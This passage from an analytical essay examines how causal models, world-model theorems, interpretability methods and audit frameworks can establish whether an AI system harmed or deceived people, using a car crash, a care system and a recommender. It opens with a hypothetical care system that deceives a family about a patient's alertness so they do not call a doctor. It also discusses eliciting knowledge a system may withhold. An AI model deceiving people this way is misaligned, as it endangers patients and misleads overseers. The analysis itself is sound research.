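More surprisingly, the system can count as deceiving people about alertness. Suppose it tells the patient's family that she is comfortable. They would have called a doctor without the message, but they take it to mean that she is awake and well, so they do not call. The system treats such calls as a sign of discomfort, so it intended them not to call. The family falsely believes that she is alert, but the system does not believe this, because it would act the same way whether or not she was alert.

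That satisfies all three conditions of the definition of deception that Sahbane and colleagues applied to their war game, even though the system has no variable for what it deceives the family about. Under a stricter definition that required the deceiver to believe the proposition is false, the system would not have deceived anyone.

### What robust agents must have learned

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a model of their environment. These results seem to support the hope that only weak systems lack important variables.

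*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. The paper models the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which resembles a structural causal model but gives each variable a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. The changes are local interventions, such as fixing a variable's value or adding a constant to it, and random mixtures of these. The proofs assume that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables that its utility depends on, and that no single policy is best in every environment.

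Under these assumptions, the agent's optimal policies for all such changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences its utility, except in rare, finely tuned cases. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its policies still determine an approximate model. For small losses in expected utility, the model's error grows in proportion to the loss, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links.

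To illustrate the method, suppose a monitor has to report whether a simulated patient is in pain, and it scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It cannot observe the patient, but we tell it how we set up the simulation. We want to know the probability of pain when the painkiller pump is on, which is in fact 0.2.

- With the pump on, the best answer is "no pain".
- If we also set the patient to be in pain, the best answer is "pain".
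- We now mix the two set-ups, using the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The probability of pain is 0.2q + (1 − q), which equals 0.5 when q = 0.625.

An optimal monitor changes its answer at q = 0.625. Someone who knows how the monitor is scored, but not how well the pump works, can observe this change and calculate the probability of pain as 1 − 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.2. Repeating the procedure with the pump off shows whether the pump affects pain.

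This procedure starts from a list of variables. In their worked example, Richens and Everitt assume the researcher knows the environment's variables and the utility function. Every change is an intervention on a variable from that list, and they exclude changes to the list itself. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's policies contain information about how the listed variables affect each other, but not that the agent has a separate internal variable for each.

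The theorem also covers only variables that influence the agent's utility. The care system's utility depends on comfort, so unless alertness affects comfort, even a perfectly robust care system need not learn anything about alertness. (Strictly, the theorem does not apply to the care system at all, because its decision affects the patient. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases.)

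They also suggest that a model recovered in this way could support formal definitions of concepts such as harm, intent and deception. Defining harm would still require adding a cross-world assumption, because a causal Bayesian network gives only the probability of each outcome under each intervention.

### What general agents must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite set of states, and P is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and alert her. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success may fall below that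 of the best possible agent.

They prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent's first action shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and many such choices together give an estimate of the transition probability. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent without failures, the error is at most 0.1 if n = 51 and 0.05 if n = 201. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action does not need a model, and its policy contains no information about these probabilities.

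The researchers also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered model's average error still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The bound is weaker for rare events. With n = 51, no failures and P = 0.01, the error can be almost 0.02, about twice the probability. A very capable agent can therefore still poorly estimate the probability of a rare side effect, such as the allergic reaction in the case of the doctor who followed the guidelines.

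Here too, the researcher supplies the set of states. If the states record only whether a patient is comfortable, the recovered model contains only comfort. But the result does suggest a useful test, which is whether a care system can reliably achieve long sequences of goals that we state in terms of alertness. If it can, its policy must contain information about how alertness changes. Without evidence of that ability, we cannot conclude from the theorem whether the system has this information.

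The theorem also recovers how the environment works, while intent depends on what the agent believes. Richens, Abel and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model, assuming the agent acts nearly optimally according to it. But transition probabilities do not generally show which of two variables in the same state causes the other. If clicks and polarization change in the same time step, a recommender could achieve every goal involving them without learning whether polarization causes clicks or both are separate effects of the content. The verdict on whether it intended to polarize users depends on this distinction.

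The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that observe only part of the state. Neither the 2024 theorem nor the 2025 one shows that an agent divides the world into the same variables that we do.

### Translating between two sets of variables

If the variables differ, someone has to translate between them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for a single agent that replaces its model, or ontology, with a better one. The agent's goal refers to states of the old model and may not be well defined in the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent can't plan until it has a well-defined procedure for resolving it.

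One approach he considers is to map the states of the new model to those of the old one and then apply the old utility function. Suppose the care system learns to distinguish alert comfort from sedated comfort. The map takes both to "comfortable", so the translated goal assigns both a utility of 1, even though the new model represents them as different states.

Translating our utilities into the coarser model does not work well either, because "comfortable" can have only one utility. We could use an average, which would be 0.7 if half of the comfortable patients were sedated. Sedating the next patient would still not lower the utility that the system calculates.

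Sometimes neither model is a finer version of the other. Suppose the care system learned to recognize comfort from steady breathing, little movement and no use of the call button. Its "comfort" category would include patients who are resting, sedated, or in pain but too weak to press the button. We cannot calculate comfort or alertness from that category.

A system's model may also make finer distinctions than ours. For example, a hospital's model might have a single value for sedation, while the system has learned that one sedative impairs patients' memory for weeks and another does not. Under the hospital's model, choosing the first drug over the second causes no harm, but the system has the information to show that it does.

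Paul Christiano and colleagues called the problem of getting such information out of a system "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose we train the care system to answer whether a patient is alert and check its answers against nurses' answers. It could learn to report what its own model contains, or learn to predict what a nurse would say. The two strategies give the same answers unless the nurse is mistaken, which is when we most need the system's information.

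### Do people and AI systems converge on the same variables?

Translation would be easier if any capable system tended to learn the same variables as people. Defenders of this idea, often called the natural abstraction hypothesis, argue that some ways of dividing up the world are useful to almost any learner.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about a set of observations but explain them with different latent variables, which neither agent observes directly. It proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's latents must be a function of the other's. Roughly, a latent is natural if different parts of the observations are independent once we know its value, and if each part is enough to work out that value. The result holds approximately when these conditions do.

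Alertness may come close to meeting the conditions. Whether a patient opens her eyes, whether she answers questions and what her brain waves look like are correlated mainly because they all depend on how alert she is. If a system predicted the same signs as we do, and its latents explained the correlations, we could calculate alertness from those latents. But a care system that observes only breathing, movement and the call button predicts different observations, so it does not meet the theorem's starting assumption.

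Wentworth and Lorell cite the fact that human language works at all, and that neural networks seem to contain many representations people can interpret, as evidence that people and machines converge. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

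Other papers from 2026 are more cautious. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected similarity scores for chance similarity. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models and comparisons across many layers can inflate the scores. The correction removed most of the trend in global similarity measures. The representations of larger models still matched more closely in which inputs were nearest neighbors, but not in the distances between those neighbors.

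*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can remove the global trend, because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the highest score over many layers. It concludes that global convergence remains an open question. Both sides accept the agreement about neighbors.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a common similarity measure, models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models only 0.612. Since the models were similar before training, much of the similarity seems to come from their shared design. The remaining similarity was concentrated in how the models process their inputs and was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning fails. The paper treats these results as limiting the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

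*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also reports mixed results. Related concepts clustered together in three of four models, but true synonyms clustered in only one. This is more consistent with models learning which words tend to occur together than with all of them learning the same meanings.

Another objection is conceptual. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of their data, but argues that this does not show they recover the structure of reality. For example, if comfortable patients are nearly always quiet in hospital records, several systems could learn the same category, "quiet", from those records and so converge on the wrong variable.

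There is good evidence that models come to agree about which inputs are alike, but a verdict of harm requires more than that. Two systems could agree about which patients are most alike and still set different boundaries between alert and sedated, or one of them could act without using its boundary.

### Looking for our variables inside a network

Researchers can look for a particular variable inside a network instead of relying on convergence. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) proposes the theory of abstraction as a foundation for this work. The paper compares a neural network to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact in complicated ways. The network is the detailed model, with the activations of its neurons as variables, and the coarse model is an algorithm whose variables people understand.

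The main test is an interchange intervention. Suppose a network receives four items and has to output whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" have the same truth value. We suspect that some group of neurons represents whether the first two match.

1. We run the network on A, A, B, C. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the correct output is "no".
2. We run it on A, B, C, C and record the activations of the suspected neurons. Here, the first pair does not match.
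3. We run it on A, A, B, C again but replace the suspected neurons' activations with the recorded ones.

If the neurons represent whether the first pair matches, the network should now output "yes", as it would if neither pair matched. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output is the same as the algorithm's.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger and other colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, in which researchers train an invertible map from the activations to new coordinates and look for the variable there. They have usually required the map to be linear. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls on interpretability researchers to state their assumptions, notes that a 2023 study used the method to match the language model Alpaca-7B to causal models with two true-or-false variables. It points out that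 such studies assume the match between network and algorithm holds under interventions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens without the linear restriction. They prove that one can then match any network to any algorithm for the same task, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
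- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the match is so easy. If a layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, calculate any variable the algorithm uses, and then set the activations to produce the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network, so a match can exist even if the network does not use the algorithm's variables at all.

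Sutter and colleagues also matched algorithms to networks that could not solve the task. They trained small three-layer networks on the matching-pairs task. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer for the two algorithms that check whether pairs match. Even for an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy. Accuracy for a third algorithm, which copies the first item before calculating the answer, stayed near 50% with every map. The researchers attribute this to maps that were not powerful enough.

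They then used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size when the models' weights were random. The maps' accuracy was lower for the two smallest models after full training.

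The largest model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before that step, while the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear assumption attractive, but they cannot formally justify it.

Such a map could support any claim a party wants to make about a system. A lawyer trying to show that a recommender had a variable for polarization might find one in a network with random weights. A hospital could use the same method to argue that its care system had taken alertness into account.

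Testing the map on new cases is one safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map failed on the new names, which suggests that it had memorized the old ones. An auditor could train a map for alertness on some patients and test it on others with different illnesses. This would detect memorization, but it would not detect a map that had learned to compute alertness from information the system never uses.

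Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some kinds of linear map can find "parasite" features, which connect causally unrelated parts of a network whose combined effect mimics the variable the researcher is looking for. In one task, this made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations, which are more restricted, failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map. Researchers choosing a kind of map therefore have to balance the risk of missing a real variable against the risk of inventing one.

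*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes to a network's representation preserve an existing match between a detailed model and a less detailed one. It assumes that the researcher already has both models and has divided the detailed one into groups of variables. This could help an auditor check whether an earlier finding still holds after such a change, but it does not help to find the variables in the first place.

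### Letting the network supply the variables

All of these methods start with a variable that people have chosen. Researchers instead use sparse autoencoders to look for a network's own variables. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and rewrites each pattern of activations as a sum of a few latents. People then look at the texts that activate a latent and give it a name, such as "Albert Einstein".

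Researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a canonical set of latents, one that is unique and complete and whose latents can't be broken down further. Such a set would have given the network a preferred list of variables and removed much of the freedom in choosing a model of it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in two ways in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

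To test completeness, they compared eight autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for the larger model Gemma 2 2B. They inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If this improved the reconstruction of the activations, the latent had added something new. Many latents did, which shows that smaller dictionaries miss some information altogether. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the autoencoder with 768.

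To test whether latents can be broken down, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latents of a large one. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each original latent. It explained 55.47% of the variation among the originals, and many of its descriptions made sense. For example, it broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. Another language model matched such descriptions to the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

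They favor the explanation that the training method rewards descriptions with few active latents. They illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, and describe a blue square with only one.

That is the same as choosing between two variables and one merged variable in a causal model. A small autoencoder for the care system might have separate latents for comfort and alertness, while a larger one might have a single latent for "comfortable and sedated". With the merged latent, we cannot hold comfort fixed while changing alertness, which is the problem that the variable Hit caused in Bob's case. Verdicts of harm and intent could therefore depend on the dictionary size, even for the same network.

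Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small language models and no very large autoencoders. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and another method might still find them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that autoencoders also have latents with several hidden meanings and latents that duplicate each other.

For now, Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task. An auditor of the care system could choose a size that separates comfort from alertness, but only after someone realized that the difference matters to patients.

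## Judging harm and intent over several models at once

When nobody can show that a single model is correct, we can apply the definition in every acceptable model and compare the verdicts. This suits the definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues, who do not expect a dispute to have a unique "correct" model.

### Four models of the car

Bob and the manufacturer disagree about whether the car could have alerted him, and they could also disagree about the default utility. With two possibilities for each, there are four models. All four include the variables for hitting the fence and hitting the stationary car. In all four, Bob's actual injury has a utility of 0.5, and he would have reacted to an alert in time.

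| Car's options | Default utility | Harm | Strict harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing, fence | 1 | yes | no |
| do nothing, fence, alert | 1 | yes | yes |
| do nothing, fence | 0.5 | no | no |
| do nothing, fence, alert | 0.5 | no | no |

If the default is 0.5, Bob's outcome equals the default, so H1 fails and adding options to the model cannot help him. He should therefore argue about the default first, and he needs the alert only to show strict harm. The manufacturer could defeat the claim by arguing that nobody so close to a stationary car can expect to escape unhurt. If it loses that argument, it can still defend the shorter list of options and argue that the car was justified in harming Bob.

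But the two choices are connected. The argument for the lower default assumes that Bob could not have avoided injury, so it is weak if an alert would have saved him. Rejecting the last row for this reason leaves three models, in which adding the alert is enough to establish harm as well as strict harm.

The table also simplifies the default. For any default d from 0.5 to 1, the amount of harm is d − 0.5, so Bob is harmed whenever d is above 0.5. Representing the disagreement by a default interval from 0.5 to 1 would decide the dispute in the manufacturer's favor, because *Quantifying Harm*, by Beckers and colleagues, measures harm from the bottom of the interval. The paper allows intervals for a different purpose, to cover cases where people expect a range of outcomes. If they expect a birthday gift worth $15 to $20, for example, a cheaper gift harms the child and a more expensive one benefits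 her.

### Probabilities over models

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent an agent's uncertainty with an epistemic state (Pr, K, u). K is a set of pairs, each consisting of a causal model and a context. Pr gives the probability of each pair before the agent acts, and u gives the utility of every complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables.

For simplicity, they assume that all the models in K have the same variables and ranges, so the two-option and three-option models of the car cannot both belong to K. We can avoid this problem by giving the car three options in every model and letting the models differ in whether an alerted Bob hits the stationary car.

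Suppose tests of drivers suggest a 0.7 probability that Bob would have avoided it. With a default utility of 1, the car certainly harmed him, and the probability that it strictly harmed him is 0.7.

The same probabilities give a degree of blameworthiness. Let φ be the outcome, a the action taken and a′ an alternative. Define

δ = max{0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)}.

The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to a′, is

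δ · (N − max{0, c(a′) − c(a)}) / N,

where c is the expected cost of an action and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The overall degree is the highest one for any alternative.

Steering into the fence made Bob's injury certain, while an alert would have left a 0.3 probability of injury. If an alert costs no more than steering, the car's degree of blameworthiness for the injury is 0.7. If the alert costs 2 more and N = 10, the degree falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The definition includes a cost term because we do not usually blame someone for not sacrificing their own life to save another person. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of the reduction is "somewhat subjective".

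The degree also depends on how we describe the outcome. If φ is "Bob has a mild injury", the degree is 1 before any reduction for cost, because doing nothing would have left him with a severe injury instead.

The probabilities in Pr need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who has drunk several beers and thinks an accident unlikely, and a doctor who has not read the warnings about a drug. We would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. Similarly, if published tests showed that some drivers react within 8 seconds, a manufacturer could not avoid blame by assuming that none do.

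An individual's degree of blame can seem too low when many agents contribute to an outcome. If each fisherman justifiably expects the others to overfish, his restraint would probably not save the fish stocks, so his degree of blame may be far below an equal share. Yet the fishermen as a group have a degree of blame close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave how to divide the group's blame to further research.

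The degree of blameworthiness is the same whether the figure of 0.7 reflects uncertainty about a fixed fact about Bob or real chance in how he would have reacted. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats chance along the causal path as a reason to lower responsibility. In its example, a poisoner whose cyanide killed only because of a coin toss still caused the death, but is less responsible than if the poison had been certain to kill.

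The default utility is a norm, so a probability for it means something different from a probability for Bob's reaction. Suppose someone gives the default of 1 a probability of 0.5, treats it as independent of Bob's reaction, and concludes that the car strictly harmed him with probability 0.35. More tests of drivers could correct the 0.7 for Bob's reaction but not the 0.5 for the default. The 0.5 might be a forecast of a court's ruling, which would help an insurer decide whether to settle. The court can't use that forecast to make its ruling, because it has to choose the default itself. Once it has chosen, the probability of strict harm is either 0.7 or 0.

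### Intent under uncertainty

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent also uses an epistemic state, but it gives a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the recommender assigns probability q to a model in which polarization causes clicks, and 1 − q to a model in which both are separate effects of outrage content. A click adds 1 to its utility, and showing outrage content subtracts 0.2.

Showing outrage content therefore has an expected utility of 0.8. If polarization were certain anyway, plain content would get a click only in the model where polarization causes clicks, so its expected utility would be q. The recommender intended the polarization if and only if q is at least 0.8.

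At q = 0.75, the recommender did not intend to polarize the user, although by its own estimate polarization was probably how it would get the click. The smaller the penalty for showing outrage content, the higher q has to be before the polarization counts as intended, and if there is no penalty, q has to be 1.

An auditor's uncertainty affects the result differently from the recommender's. Suppose the recommender is certain of one of the two models, but the auditor does not know which and assigns probability 0.75 to the one where polarization causes clicks. The auditor's probability that the recommender intended the polarization is then 0.75. An auditor who reports a probability of intent therefore has to say whether the recommender or the auditor was unsure.

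### When every model has to agree

A cautious auditor could assert only the verdicts that hold in every acceptable model. In the four-model table, this rules out "the car harmed Bob", "the car did not harm Bob" and both verdicts on strict harm. The auditor could still assert that steering into the fence left Bob better off than doing nothing would have, since that holds in all four models. But if Bob has the burden of proof, he loses because there is no verdict on harm.

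*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of test questions for language models, gives "Ambiguous" as the correct answer to 46 questions about causation because human raters were closely divided, not because causal models disagreed. In one story, Billy enters a room at nine, as someone had asked him to, and an alarm that needs only one person in the room goes off. Suzy could also be responsible. Fifteen raters answered yes and ten answered no. A court could not answer "Ambiguous", because it has to decide for one side.

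Agreement is easier to reach when the models differ only in which events occurred. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an audit method for groups of AI agents and robots that send each other signed messages. If messages are missing, the method considers every way of completing the record that fits the remaining evidence. It uses the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to give each agent a range of responsibility.

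For example, suppose agent A ordered a robot arm to move, and the arm injured a worker. A message from agent B is missing and may have contained the same order. If B sent no order, A's responsibility is 1 and B's is 0. If B sent the same order, either order alone was enough to move the arm, and each agent's responsibility is 1/2. The method would give a range of 1/2 to 1 for A and 0 to 1/2 for B.

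Du and Chen separate the causal facts from the duties each agent had. When they held the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that an auditor must report the standard together with the verdict.

They also tested the method on 300 simulated accidents for which no agent was responsible. It assigned responsibility to no one, while language models acting as judges always named someone, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. However, the correct answers came from rerunning the simulation with different actions, much as the method does. The result therefore shows that the method can recover such answers, but not that its definition of responsibility is right.

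### Acting on the worst case

An agent that has to act cannot withhold a verdict. Suppose the designers of Bob's car do not know whether an alerted driver would react in time. Bob's utility would be:

| Action | Bob reacts in time | Bob reacts too late |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| steer into the fence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| alert Bob | 1 | 0 |

Maximizing the worst possible utility means choosing the fence, but alerting Bob has the higher expected utility if the probability that he reacts in time is 0.7. If the designers know only that this probability is between 0.4 and 0.8, they could compare each action's lowest expected utility, which is 0.5 for the fence and 0.4 for the alert. The manufacturer could therefore defend its design as the cautious choice. Minimizing the largest possible regret favors neither action, because either could turn out to be 0.5 worse than the other.

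Beckers and colleagues point out that such rules can apply to harm as well as utility, in which case the result again depends on the default. For example, a doctor can prescribe medication that keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, or perform surgery that usually cures her, with a utility of 1, but kills her with a small probability p. If the default utility is 1, surgery has the lower expected harm. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and is the better choice.

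The ranking also reverses in the car example. With a default of 1, the expected harm is 0.5 for the fence and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the alert. With a default of 0.5, the fence's expected harm falls to 0 while the alert's stays at 0.15. The ranking therefore still depends on the default after averaging over the uncertain equation.

A stricter rule would forbid any action that harms someone in at least one acceptable model. This rule can forbid every option, as it does in the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The table gives the share of patients each option harms, assuming the hidden factors are independent.

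| Option | Default action: no treatment | Default utility: being cured |
|---|---|---|
| no treatment | 0% | 46% |
| treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

We calculated the 46%, and the other figures in the last column come from Beckers and colleagues. Their figure for treatment 2 is 20%, while a but-for test gives 16%, because they count the treatment as killing patients before the disease can. Every option harms someone in at least one column, so the rule forbids all three, including doing nothing. Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case harm avoids this problem and favors treatment 1.

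Beckers and colleagues object to the default in the middle column because, under that default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Minimizing harm would therefore favor no treatment over treatment 2, although more patients survive with treatment 2.

Worst-case rules also ignore how likely the worst case is. In another of their examples, a trip in a driverless car at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. The worst outcome is death at either speed, so a worst-case rule ranks the two speeds equally. If the car can also stay parked, the rule always rules out driving.

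### Reporting the model with the verdict

An auditor can state which assumptions each verdict depends on, rather than giving no verdict or one that sounds too certain. For Bob's car, the auditor could report that the car harmed him if he was entitled to escape unhurt, and that the harm was strict if the car could have alerted him and he would have reacted in time. The car did not harm him if a mild injury was the best outcome he could expect. This covers all four models and shows each side which assumption to challenge.

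*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives similar advice for investigating failures of AI systems that write software. It recommends stating the cause of a failure as a structured claim, with an explicit account of which component was responsible for what. A component that checks code should not be blamed for an error just because it could have caught it, if nobody had assigned it that check.

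Such a report requires data on every variable in the competing models. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) expresses several definitions of accountability as structural causal models, so that designers can work out which data to log for each. Designers who expect a dispute could log enough data for all the models the parties are likely to propose.

### Who draws up the set

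A set of models does not come with a natural way to weight its members. The car harmed Bob in two of the four models, but that does not mean the probability of harm is 50%. If we add two more models by pairing a default of 0.8 with each list of options, the car harmed him in four of the six, although we have learned nothing new about the accident.

Agreement between models can also be misleading when they all share a mistake. If every model of a recommender leaves out polarization, they may all imply that the recommender harmed nobody.

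Whoever chooses the set of models can also influence the result, because adding one model can block a verdict that must hold in every model.

A fixed rule for generating the set of models would limit the freedom to choose them. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) builds such a rule into a definition of causation. Beckers starts with one model and simplifies it by removing arrows, so that some outcomes become a matter of chance. One event causes another if the second depends on the first in at least one permitted simplification. Beckers considers the simplified models plausible to someone not fully confident in the original, but less plausible the more they simplify it.

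In the five-variable model of the rock throwers, his rule removes the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle. Without that arrow, the bottle may or may not shatter if Suzy's rock misses. It might therefore have stayed whole if she had not thrown, so her throw is a cause. But the rule cannot add missing variables, so it treats both throws the same way in the three-variable model.

Du and Chen's method has a similar limit. It can account for what a missing message might have contained, but it cannot detect influence that never passed through the recorded channel.
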